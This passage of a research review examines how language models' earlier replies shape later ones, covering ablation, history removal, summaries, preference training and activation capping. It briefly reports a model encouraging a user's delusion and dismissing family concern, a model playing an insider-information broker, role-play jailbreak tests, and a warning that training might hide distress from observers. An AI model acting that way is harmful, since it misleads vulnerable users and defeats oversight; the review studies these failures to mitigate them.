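A different system prompt can have an even larger effect. When Armstrong changed the system prompt to describe Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. The ten heads that had carried the coupling under the survey prompt pushed it in the opposite direction under the assistant prompt. In the other five models Armstrong tested with both prompts, the share changed by 2 to 17 percentage points, and mostly the same heads remained important.

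The reversal suggests that carry-over is not a fixed property of a model. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a related problem in longer conversations, where steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points. Armstrong's conversations contain only two questions, so a direction that removes nearly all the coupling there might not work as well after twenty turns.

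### What removal costs

An intervention that removes the influence of earlier answers is of little use if it also damages the model's other abilities. Armstrong tested for such damage using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Armstrong also checked whether the model still gave the same answer to each question with nothing before it.

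Removing the direction at every position did little harm in most models but badly damaged Gemma-2-27B, whose perplexity became 15 times as high and whose MMLU score fell by 23 points. Most of the harm came from removing it at the first token of the text. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to that token whatever it is, and some of the values there are enormous, so later positions seem to depend on it as a fixed reference point. Removing the direction everywhere except the first token, which Armstrong calls sparing the *attention sink*, avoided most of the harm and still left at most 14% of the coupling.

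| Model | Rise in perplexity, every position | Rise in perplexity, first token spared | Standalone answers unchanged, every position | Standalone answers unchanged, first token spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,440% | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 0.3% | 72% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 0.2% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 1.3% | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 0.3% | 30% | 91% |
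| Other 14 instruction-tuned models | 0–8% | 0–1% | 59–98% | 78–99% |

When the removal skipped the first token, MMLU scores changed by at most 3.5 points in each of the 19 models. Removing only part of the direction, or removing it from fewer layers, worked less well. Even the best of these settings raised perplexity by 17% to 61% in three of the Qwen3 models and almost quadrupled it in Gemma-2-27B.

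Removing the shared direction did the most damage in models where it lined up with the main direction in which activity varies on ordinary text (rank correlation 0.73). In those models, the direction evidently also carries information that the model needs for other purposes, and removing it takes that information away.

The shifts in standalone answers are harder to dismiss. Sixteen of the 19 models kept at least 90% of their answers when the first token was spared, but Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 78%, Qwen3-4B kept 66% and Qwen3-1.7B kept 60%. Armstrong's summary mentions only the two Qwen3 models. In those two models, the average shift was about 9 to 11 in log-odds, nearly as large as their typical confidence. The shared direction seems to carry part of a model's general tendency to say Yes or No, so "commitment" may be too narrow a name for it.

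Because of this overlap, ablation might reduce the influence of many things besides an earlier answer. A good check would be to give the model a relevant fact, such as a definition of "sport", and see whether the fact still changes its answer after the direction is removed. Armstrong also didn't measure how much ablation hurts performance on tasks that need consistent answers, such as the earlier questions about the age of a bridge, where some coupling is desirable.

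### A user's argument and the model's own answer

Armstrong's results look rather different from those found when a user argues for a wrong answer. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model factual questions with four options, along with either a neutral message or a user's argument for a wrong option. In cases where the argument had succeeded, they replaced the output of one part of the network at a time with that part's output from the neutral conversation.

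One or two attention heads accounted for much of the effect. Restoring a single head raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 66 points in Gemma-3-12B. Restoring two heads in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 raised it by 80 points. These heads mostly copy whichever option they attend to, and the user's argument makes them attend to a different one. In Llama, restoring only where the head attended, and not the content it drew from each position, recovered 42 of the 47 points.

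Model size could explain why a user's persuasion appears to work through fewer parts of a model than the model's own answer does. Sun and colleagues tested no model above 12 billion parameters, while Armstrong found the most widely spread effects in models with 70 billion or more. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which both studies used, ten heads were enough to carry all of the coupling.

The tasks also require different things of a network. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the persuasive text supports one of the options listed in the prompt, and a head can copy that option. In Armstrong's, the second question is new, and a Yes to the first may be a reason to answer No, so copying the earlier word is not enough. Comparing the two effects directly would require using the same questions and models, and testing whether removing Armstrong's direction also weakens the user's influence.

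### Whose answer it was

The first answer in Armstrong's experiment always appears in the model's own turn. No control has another speaker give it, so the results can't show that the effect depends on the answer being the model's own. A Yes from the user, or from another survey respondent, might produce the same direction at its token and influence the next answer in the same way. Armstrong's comparison of the earlier answer to the evidence in Bigelow and colleagues' Bayesian account doesn't resolve this, because evidence can come from any speaker.

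Other experiments vary who an earlier answer is attributed to without looking inside the model, and their results are mixed. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B answer multiple-choice questions with a short explanation, then asked each question again and added a claim that a different answer was correct. In some versions, the model's original explanation and answer came before the claim, either in the model's own turn or as another participant's solution.

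In both versions, a correct solution protected the model against a false claim, removing most of the influence of an unsupported claim and about half the influence of one with a persuasive argument. A wrong solution made the model equally hard to correct. An unsupported but correct claim fixed 80% of the model's wrong answers when the wrong solution was absent, but only 23% when it was present. For this model at least, having a worked solution in the context seems to matter more than whose solution it is.

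Attribution mattered more in two other studies. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) planted opinions on moral questions and found that models stuck to the same opinion far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgement, though the effect was much weaker in newer models. *Who Flips?* (2026) showed models an argument against their answer, and sometimes told them that they had produced it themselves in an earlier session. Adding this claim made every model change its answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Among the Qwen models, the increase was 18.7 points with 4 billion parameters and 2.9 with 35 billion.

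A bare Yes contains no reasoning, so it is closer to a planted opinion than to Ni's worked solutions, and the label could matter more. The one-word answers also limit how far Armstrong's results apply. A long reply to a user contains an argument, a tone and many separate claims, and the survey doesn't show that removing a single direction would cancel their influence.

A small change to Armstrong's design would supply the missing control. The experimenter could put the same Yes or No in the user's message as another respondent's answer, then measure the direction at that token and the effect on the model's answer to the second question. If both were the same as before, the network would be encoding that somebody had said Yes, regardless of who. If the model's own first answer had a larger effect, patching could show whether the difference arises when the model writes that answer or when later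 positions attend to it.

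## Removing or rewriting the model's earlier turns

The software that assembles a conversation can omit, shorten or replace the model's earlier replies. Anyone who controls the conversation history can do this, whereas removing a direction from the network, as Armstrong did, requires access to the model's internal activity. A shorter context also takes less compute to process. However, an earlier reply may contain information needed for the next one.

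### Five versions of the same history

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested how much a model's later replies get worse when its earlier ones are removed. The researchers sampled 300 real conversations, half from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and half from ShareLM, which pools logs from several sources. Each conversation had 5 to 10 exchanges and contained at least one word associated with mathematics or coding, though some were about policy or fiction. Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 answered the user's messages, from the second onward, using five versions of the conversation history.

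The first version kept the full conversation. The second kept the user's messages but replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary written by the model under test. The third kept only the latest exchange. The fourth kept all the user's messages but replaced each reply with "[Response provided]". The fifth contained only the current message.

GPT-5 compared each reply written from a shorter history with the one written from the full history. It picked the better reply or declared a tie, once for quality and once for staying on topic. For each shorter history, the table shows how many of the four models did about as well as they did with the full history, or better.

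| History the model saw | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Latest exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| No history | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries often beat the full history. But the standard for "about as well" is generous, because the researchers treated a difference as negligible if the two confidence intervals were no more than 10 percentage points apart. If each win rate had a margin of error of 3 points, the full history could win 16 points more often and the two would still count as comparable.

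The summaries and the latest exchange used roughly an eighth of the context. The full history grows with every exchange, while the shorter versions stay nearly the same length. Within a 5,000-token limit, the model could complete an average of four to six eight-round conversations with the shorter histories and one with the full history.

Summaries also cut the median reply length by about 25%. In one conversation, the user first asked for a function that divides a table of testimonies into segments, and later for a small test function that splits a single text. With its full history, the model reused almost all of the old function in a 21,174-character reply and never wrote the new one. With summaries, it wrote the requested function in a 5,065-character reply.

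Some of the advantage may come from a limit on output length. The paper lists a maximum of 1,024 tokens for Qwen3-4B with thinking enabled, and GPT-5 flagged some of that model's replies for stopping mid-sentence. A history that leads to shorter replies would help a model finish within the limit, even if the full history did no other harm.

### Which messages need the earlier replies

GPT-5 also sorted user messages by how much they depended on the conversation. It classified 36.4% as new requests that made sense on their own, such as asking for an outline of an unmade Wes Anderson film after a request about Christopher Nolan. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on something earlier, such as asking for Python instead of Java. The remaining 33.1% referred to the conversation without concrete feedback, as in "Reflect on your response".

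In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 40% of messages as referring to nothing earlier than the previous exchange. Many of the others must have referred further back, yet most models did about as well with only the latest exchange. One likely reason is that a revised essay or program usually contains most of the previous version, so the latest reply preserves the work of several turns.

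Removing the model's earlier replies made little difference to its answers to new requests. On follow-ups, where the earlier replies should matter most, answers written without them still won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. The researchers read 50 of the follow-ups that went better without the replies and found that many contained enough instruction for the model to start again using only the user's messages.

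These proportions depend on which conversations are sampled. A mostly technical conversation probably contains more messages that stand alone than one about a bereavement or a quarrel, and the tone of its earlier replies matters less.

### What carries over when the replies stay

The paper's leading example involves UMAP and t-SNE, two methods for drawing complicated data as a flat map. A user asks GPT-5.2 for a UMAP function, and the code it writes sets the measure of distance between data points to Jaccard, which suits rows of yes-or-no values. The user later writes "Use TSNE instead". GPT-5.2 keeps the Jaccard setting in the new t-SNE function when its earlier replies are in context, but uses standard settings when they are removed.

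The researchers count the first version as a bug because they consider Jaccard incompatible with the usual t-SNE routine in scikit-learn, a Python library. This is doubtful, since that routine generally accepts Jaccard distance. The data had not changed either, so keeping the setting may have been sensible. The judge gave the first version 3 out of 10 and gave 8 to the version written without the earlier replies. The example does show carry-over, but a carried-over mistake can be hard to tell from a reasonable decision to stay consistent.

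A clearer case involves Vico, an Android charting library. GPT-5.2 imported parts of it from locations that don't exist. When the user pasted in the correct usage, GPT-5.2 agreed and corrected the function names but kept the invented locations. When the researchers removed GPT-5.2's earlier replies, it wrote the correct locations.

Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged context pollution in 104 (14.3%) of 729 GPT-5.2 replies from 150 WildChat conversations. The flagged replies appeared in 39.3% of the conversations. The categories below account for 103 of the 104.

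| Kind of context pollution | What happens | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override | The model follows an earlier reply's task or story instead of the new instruction | 39 |
| Code carry-over | Faulty code or the syntax of the wrong language returns | 30 |
| Factual carry-over | The model repeats an earlier false claim | 27 |
| Reasoning carry-over | Wordy or repetitive reasoning returns, sometimes at greater length | 6 |
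| Formula carry-over | The model misapplies an earlier formula | 1 |

For the three most common kinds of pollution, the researchers replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, from Wikipedia or a collection of code, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge no longer flagged any of the 96 replies. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies, not the length of the context, causes the pollution.

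The conclusion is plausible, but the test was almost certain to support it. The judge looks for harm that comes from an earlier reply, and a passage about an unrelated subject contains nothing relevant to repeat. The researchers also retested only replies that the judge had already flagged. Some of those would probably have passed on a second attempt with the original history, because the model's output varies. Rerunning the flagged turns unchanged would show how many.

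The filler also affected what the model wrote next. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the planted replies as if it had written them and described them as garbage text.

### Arithmetic without the earlier attempts

Math problems give a firmer test because each has a correct answer. The researchers used 103 school word problems, presented piece by piece in the format of Laban and Hayashi. They either kept each model's earlier replies or replaced them with a placeholder. Replacing the replies partly restored accuracy.

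In one problem, John has an 80-foot tree, turns 80% of it into four-foot logs, cuts each log into five planks and sells the planks for $1.20 each. He gets 16 logs, 80 planks and $96. When Qwen3-4B knew only the height of the tree, it assumed a trunk 10 inches wide and calculated the tree's volume. It kept working with volumes in each later turn and ended with 16.3 logs and $97.80. The assumed width would have cancelled out in exact arithmetic. But the model miscalculated the volume, which it didn't need, as 44.2 cubic feet instead of about 43.6, and the later turns built on that figure.

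Without its earlier replies, the model saw all the facts together at the end and solved the problem correctly. This is causal evidence that models' own replies contribute to the losses in such conversations. Laban and Hayashi's original comparison could not establish this. The recovery was only partial, so something else must also contribute, perhaps the scattered format or the placeholders.

### Other models' replies and a model as judge

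In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the original logs, so other models had written most or all of them. The results therefore show how the four models respond to text labeled as the assistant's, which may differ from how they respond to their own text. In a further test, the researchers fed each model's own replies back into later rounds. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, omitting these replies worked better than keeping them, whereas keeping the replies from the original logs had worked better. GPT-4 wrote the WildChat replies, so a small model may lose less when the omitted replies are its own.

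Another possible problem is bias in the judge, GPT-5. One of the researchers checked 60 of its verdicts and agreed with 54 on quality and 55 on staying on topic. This suggests the verdicts are reasonable, but a person and a model can share a preference for short, tidy answers. GPT-5 also read the models' reasoning where it was available, so it could have penalised rambling that no user would see. Judging only the final answers gave broadly similar results.

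GPT-5 saw the full conversation when judging, so the earlier replies could have influenced its verdicts too, perhaps by making it favour continuity for its own sake. When the researchers showed it only the user's messages, replies written without the assistant's history often did as well as those written with it. But a judge that can't see the earlier replies can't detect when a new one contradicts them, and such contradictions are one of the main drawbacks of removing the history.

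The instructions in the placeholder condition explained the placeholders and also told the model to focus only on the user's latest message. That advice alone might reduce the number of replies that answer an old question, so a fair comparison would give the same advice to a model with the full history.

### Deciding turn by turn

Because some messages need the earlier replies and others don't, the researchers trained a classifier to choose between keeping all of them and omitting all of them. It uses the type of message, the length of the history, the round number and numerical representations of the text to estimate the probability that GPT-5 would prefer the reply written with the full history. For turn i, the software calculates

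$$S_i = P_i(\text{full history wins}) - \lambda\,\frac{l_i}{\bar{l}},$$

where l is the length of the earlier replies in tokens, the bar marks the average length, and λ sets the penalty for length. It keeps the replies if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the probability is 0.5, λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.35. A history of average length scores 0.4 and stays, while one twice as long scores 0.3 and goes.

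The researchers trained the classifier on GPT-5.2's replies and then applied it to the other three models.

| Model | Turns at least as good as with the full history | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.5% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.7% | 43.5% |

The first column probably makes the method look better than it is, because a turn that keeps the full history can't fall below the full-history baseline. If the classifier omitted the replies in half of GPT-5.2's turns, the 8.4% of turns that got worse would be about 17% of the turns it changed. The classifier was also a weak predictor of the judge's preference. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.61 out of 1, and no single feature had a statistically clear effect. The gains may therefore come more from the many turns where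 keeping or omitting the replies makes little difference than from accurately identifying the turns where it matters.

### Dropping the history or checking it

In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in non-thinking models. They also left the history in place and prompted the models to check their answers, but this did not fully solve the problem. Checking leaves the wrong totals in the context and may draw more attention to them. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B to check a wrong draft, its accuracy on one competition fell further.

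Removing a model's earlier turns lowers the chance of new mistakes but can't correct an old one. Suppose a model keeping a running total answers 58 when the correct total is 57. If the software then keeps only the latest total, the model can add every later number correctly and still finish one too high. The model would need the user's earlier messages to recover the true total, so a method that deletes both sides of the conversation can make the first mistake permanent.

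### Inertia in agents

An agent depends more heavily on its history, because that history contains the results of its actions as well as its own text. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes *conversational inertia*, a model's tendency to imitate its earlier responses as if they were worked examples. Putting examples in a prompt is a standard way to show a model what to do, and an agent's previous actions look much like such examples, even when the actions were useless.

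Wan and colleagues found strong *diagonal attention* in such cases. The model attends to the first word of an earlier response while writing the first word of a new one, then to the second while writing the second, so a plot of its attention shows a diagonal line. The pattern resembles copying with the old response as a template. This evidence is correlational, since a model might attend in this way whenever two responses need the same format.

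They also compared actions taken from the same state with more or less of the history in the context, and found stronger inertia with more history. Holding the state fixed rules out that agents repeat themselves only because later stages of a task call for similar actions. But a longer history also gives the agent more information about its surroundings. For example, an agent looking for a key needs a record of the drawers it has opened, but a record of nine opened drawers also gives it nine examples of opening a drawer.

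*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses a similar term for models that stick to earlier reasoning even after new instructions have made some of it invalid or obsolete. GPT-4o rated how strongly each final answer followed the reply before it (weak, moderate or strong), and it rated most of them strong. The researchers traced most failures in these conversations to earlier responses, which had either misled the model or passed on an error.

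The ratings looked similar whether the earlier reply was good or bad. Strong inertia is therefore not a fault in itself, because a model that closely follows a correct reply will usually be right. If models follow good and bad replies to the same degree, deleting all of them removes helpful influence as well as harmful influence, and the net effect depends on how many of the replies were good.

### Compaction and fresh chats

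Coding products already shorten long conversation histories. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes how Claude Code, Codex and Cursor discard tool output and the model's old reasoning or store them elsewhere, summarise early turns as the context fills up, and let users clear or compact a conversation. Other tools use separate files to save the information that would be hardest to reconstruct, such as bug fixes and general constraints.

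These methods mainly save space. They usually take effect when a record has become very long, but a wrong assumption can do damage by the third turn. Compaction also does not reliably restore a model's usual manner. In Ding and colleagues' long coding sessions, it moved the model away from normal assistant behaviour about as often as it moved the model closer to it.

Starting a new chat is the most thorough form of removal. In Shnaidman's tests, deleting the whole history restored normal answers far more reliably than retracting the user's argument did. But the user then has to repeat any information the new conversation needs.

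In one WildChat conversation, GPT-4 had written a program that should have kept a population of ten candidate solutions. After the user reported a wrong count, GPT-4's successive repairs produced populations of two, then eight, then two again. Each time, GPT-4 rearranged the same two variables and never examined the function that created new candidates in pairs. The user finally asked it to write a passage, including the code, to paste into a new chat. Such a passage would leave out the failed repairs, but it would still include the faulty function and might also include a wrong description of the fault.

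### When removal does harm

Some follow-ups make no sense without the reply they refer to. One user asked for references, then wrote "The second one is not working". If the list has been removed, the model can't identify which reference to replace. Keeping that one reply would be enough. The researchers suggest storing short summaries as an index and loading a full reply only when a message needs it. This works if the software detects that a message refers to an earlier reply, which is easy for "the second one" and harder for a remark that relies on a recommendation from an hour earlier without mentioning it.

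Promises are riskier to remove, because the user remembers them even if the model can't see them. Suppose a shop's assistant agrees to waive a delivery charge and the software then removes that reply. The assistant may ask for the charge in its next message. The customer would have a fair complaint, because they wanted the earlier reply to influence the later one. But each message could still look good to a judge that reads only the customer's side of the conversation.

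Removing earlier turns can also delete information the model needs to finish its work. An agent that has moved half of a set of files needs to know which ones it moved. A record of its actions and their results may be enough, so software could keep that record and remove the model's commentary. In ordinary chat, the work and the commentary are harder to separate because the work in progress is often the reply itself, such as a draft letter or a proof.

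### What a summary can carry forward

One-sentence summaries did best in the main comparison, but they could preserve some of the influence that removal should prevent. In the bakery example, a summary might be "The assistant called the plan brilliant and listed its strengths," which omits most of the enthusiastic prose but keeps the verdict. In Armstrong's experiment, a one-word answer was enough to shift the next answer, so a short summary can contain enough information to cause that kind of carry-over.

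A false claim can persist in the same way. Qwen3-4B once listed *The Handmaid's Tale*, which has an adult narrator, among novels with child narrators, and repeated the error in a later abstract. A summary that mentioned only "several novels" would remove the error, but one that named them could preserve it and make it look more settled. In this study, the summary prompt called only for a single sentence, with no instruction to check the reply for errors.

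A summary may weaken a reply's tone more than its verdict, since it usually changes the wording. But Soligo and colleagues found that Gemma's distress persisted when its earlier replies were quoted inside a user's message, so a summary that quotes the most emotional phrase might keep some of the effect. The comparison of summaries with full histories measured quality and relevance, not opinions or mood. Ding and colleagues did measure the model's manner in their compaction test, but they changed a long coding record as a whole and didn't isolate the effect of summarizing a reply.

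An experimenter could test how much of a reply's influence survives summarising by writing a flattering and a critical reply to the same plan and having a model summarise each. They would then ask a new question about the plan after each full reply and each summary. If the log-odds of approval differed by 2 between the two full replies and by 1.5 between their summaries, the summaries would have kept three quarters of the influence. Adding summaries that state only the topic would show how much of that influence disappears when the verdict is removed. The experimenter could also ask ordinary follow-up questions in the same conversations to see whether the answers get worse.

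## Training and steering models to recover from their own text

Editing the history helps only if the software can identify which text to remove. Developers can instead change the model, either by training it further or by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. This might prevent the first bad reply or help the model recover once one is in the context. The evidence is stronger for prevention than for recovery.

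### Training Gemma to stay calm

Soligo and colleagues measured how distress builds up in Gemma-3-27B's replies, then tried to reduce it. They first added reassurance to the prompts, telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible also counted as a win. In three-turn conversations, the average score on their 0-to-10 distress scale fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. No model outside the Gemma and Gemini families reached that rate, even without reassurance.

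The researchers then used the reassured replies as training data. They kept conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1 and deleted the reassurance from the prompts. They paired 280 frustrated replies, each scoring at least 3, with calm replies to the same puzzles from conversations of the same length. The labels were imperfect, since one "calm" reply with a score of 0 contains "I feel terrible".

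They used the pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that amplified traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments. If c is the calm reply and f the frustrated one, DPO reduces

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_0(c)} - \log\frac{\pi(f)}{\pi_0(f)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the probability from the original model, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the calm reply by 2 and lowers that of the frustrated reply by 8, the bracket is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. Most of that improvement comes from making the frustrated reply less likely.

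Averaged over all the tests, the share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%. The training pairs came only from number puzzles, and 99% were from the second or third turn, yet distress also fell in eight-turn conversations, on factual questions, and after insulting or sarcastic rejections. In a separate test, where Claude Sonnet had up to 20 turns to provoke negative emotions, Gemma's scores dropped to about the level of Llama-70B and Qwen-32B, though OLMo and GPT-OSS scored lower.

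*Supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example replies, did not reduce distress, even on number puzzles, when the training set mixed 650 calm replies with 500 ordinary ones. A second version, trained on replies written like an enthusiastic teacher's, showed slightly more distress. Both versions wrote much longer replies. On puzzles with hostile or disappointed users, the average length rose from 447 words to 836 and 1,074, compared with 433 after DPO. Soligo and colleagues suggest that longer replies leave more room for emotional language. Another likely reason is that the training set included no frustrated replies for the model to learn to avoid.

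### Preventing distress without teaching recovery

The preference-trained Gemma rarely starts a spiral but often continues one. In the earlier prefill test, 38% of its continuations were distressed.

A toy calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose a reply is distressed 0.3% of the time after a calm reply and 38% of the time after a distressed one. Self-conditioning is strong here, since distress is more than a hundred times as likely after a distressed reply as after a calm one. But only about 0.5% of replies are distressed in the long run, because distress so rarely follows a calm reply. A product that switches to the calm model partway through a conversation could still produce distressed replies, because the earlier model's distress would already be in the context.

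Soligo and colleagues found no loss of ability on tests of mathematics, science, general reasoning and resistance to common misconceptions. The mathematics tests included competition problems, to check that the model hadn't learned to give up on hard tasks. Its score on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, did not fall either.

They also checked whether the training had merely hidden the distress. Changing only the last 20 layers, closest to the output, was not enough, but changing only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as changing all of them. They also used the activity in the middle layers to score 1,200 emotion words. On one frustrated conversation, the original Gemma's score for anger words averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. On the same text, the trained version's scores for negative emotions never rose above 0.2.

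The text was identical, so different wording can't explain the difference. But scores for emotion words could miss an internal state that isn't closely linked to those words, and there is no independent measure to check them against. Soligo and colleagues warn that similar training in a more capable model could suppress the expression of an emotion without removing its cause. The model might then act on a state that observers could no longer detect. The researchers would prefer to change the earlier training that makes a model unstable, and they question whether models should be trained to express almost no emotion.

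### Practice with mistakes and corrections

Preference training made Gemma favour a calm style it could already produce. But correcting a mistake may require a skill that a model has not learned, since people usually delete their errors before publishing. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model learns this skill if its training text contains mistakes followed immediately by corrections.

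The researchers used artificial school maths problems, which a program generated along with step-by-step solutions. A problem might define the number of film studios as the number of daypacks plus the number of backpacks. The most common mistake was to start calculating a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on. The researchers could insert such mistakes and their corrections automatically and know for certain which steps were wrong.

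Models trained only on correct solutions already had internal signals of these mistakes. A simple classifier applied to a model's last hidden layer predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate, and it detected about 60% of the cases where the model named one too early. Ye and colleagues used this signal to delete the faulty sentence and sample another, up to ten times per solution. This improved accuracy more than *beam search*, which keeps several likely continuations and compares them. Deleting the sentence also keeps the mistake out of the context, so the model doesn't have to recover from it.

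Training with corrections from the start worked better still. Models that saw mistakes and corrections were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text, even though the corrections left room for fewer problems. Within a reasonable range, accuracy rose with the share of steps that had an inserted mistake. Even when that share was 50%, the models rarely made such mistakes themselves. This may be because the inserted mistakes varied, so no particular wrong step became very likely.

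The timing of the training mattered. When the researchers took a model already trained on error-free solutions and trained it on corrections using *LoRA*, a method that trains a small set of added weights, the model did not improve significantly. Updating all the weights did help, given enough examples, but that is close to repeating the original training. Soligo and colleagues used LoRA successfully with only 280 pairs, so whether LoRA is enough probably depends on what the model has to learn.

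These 2024 results come from artificial problems, and each test covers a single solution. They fit the exposure-bias explanation, but they don't show that the skill would carry over to recovering from flattery or a gloomy tone.

### Training a model to abandon a bad draft

Reinforcement learning also gives a model practice with its own mistakes, but wrong drafts still misled the reasoning models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The researchers therefore trained one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, to start again after finding an error.

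The training data included 40,000 examples with wrong drafts and 40,000 with correct ones. Each wrong-draft example joined two pieces of GPT-OSS-20B's own reasoning, a check that correctly rejected the draft and a solution the model had written without seeing the draft. In the correct-draft examples, the model checked the draft and then reused its answer. The aim was to teach the model to ignore wrong drafts but not correct ones.

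The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of competition problems. The last column is the gain from training divided by the original loss.

| Competition | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after training | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (10 problems) | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 67% |
| AIME 2025 (13 problems) | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 6% |
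| HMMT 2024 (16 problems) | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 22% |
| HMMT 2025 (21 problems) | 58.6 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 18% |

The largest gain comes from only ten problems, and the other three gains are much smaller. The trained model was also noticeably worse at using correct drafts, even though half of its training examples had taught it to reuse them. It may have learned to start over too often.

Cheng and colleagues also tried cleaning up the draft without changing the model's weights. In one method, the model revises the draft before solving the problem. In the other, it writes a plan without using the draft, then keeps only the draft's steps that seem correct and fit the plan. In the Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B solved 78% of puzzles with no draft and 40% with a wrong one. Revising the wrong draft raised the score to 57%, and filtering it raised the score to 75%. On HMMT 2025, revising worked better than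 filtering. The model solved 62% of problems with revising, 46% with filtering, and 59% with no draft.

Both methods at least double the compute required, and both depend on the model's judgement of the draft. If the software already knows that a draft is wrong, deleting it takes less compute and restores the accuracy the model has without a draft. Cleaning makes more sense when nobody knows whether the draft is right, or when a wrong draft contains useful steps.

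### Limiting how far the persona can move

Retraining is unnecessary if software can correct the model's internal activity as it runs. Lu and colleagues did this with *activation capping*, which stops a model's internal state from moving too far from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. If h is the state at one layer, v the direction of the axis and τ the lowest position allowed, the new state is

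$$h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 2. A state at position 0.5 moves up to 2, while a state at position 3 stays where it is. Armstrong's ablation would move both states to the same position.

They set the limit near the average position of ordinary assistant replies and applied it at every token, in eight of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. They tested it on 1,100 harmful requests, each paired with an instruction to play a character likely to comply. The rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, and scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

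A 60% reduction still leaves many harmful replies when the starting rate is high. If 80% of replies were harmful without the cap, 32% would be harmful with it. The researchers also chose the layers and the limit using these same requests and tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. To compare settings, they added together the changes on the four ability tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

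These tests measure whether a model resists a harmful role in a single reply. The evidence for longer conversations comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they had discovered a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen encouraged the belief and dismissed their family's concern. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap on, Qwen hedged its claims and steered the user toward healthier behaviour.

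Replaying the messages shows that the cap changed the replies, but not that the cap helped Qwen recover from its own earlier words. The cap was active from the start, so the encouraging replies never entered the context. To test recovery, an experimenter could leave the first ten uncapped replies in the history and turn on the cap at the eleventh.

Another case study suggests that a model can sometimes return to the assistant role without the cap. Qwen was playing a broker of insider information and giving unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its internal state returned to the usual assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Its earlier replies were still in the context, so they did not hold it in the broker role permanently.

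The cap's effect also depends on the language of the conversation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate measurements in English. In all 30 other languages, the model's average default state lay below the limit set from English. A cap meant to leave normal English replies alone would therefore shift normal replies in those languages, generally most in languages with little text on the web.

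Yoo and colleagues did not apply the cap, so its effect on the quality of those replies is unclear. They instead pushed the model toward the assistant end of the axis by a fixed amount. In nine languages, the strongest push cut the share of replies giving clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%, and the English axis worked nearly as well as each language's own. Setting a separate limit for each language may therefore matter more than finding a separate axis.

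### Models that interrupt themselves

A model sometimes returns to its topic without outside correction. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while pushing each one toward an unrelated topic. They did this by boosting, at every token, one feature from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features.

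In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers boosted a feature for body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, then interrupted itself with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained an irrelevant reference to optics because the researchers were still boosting the feature.

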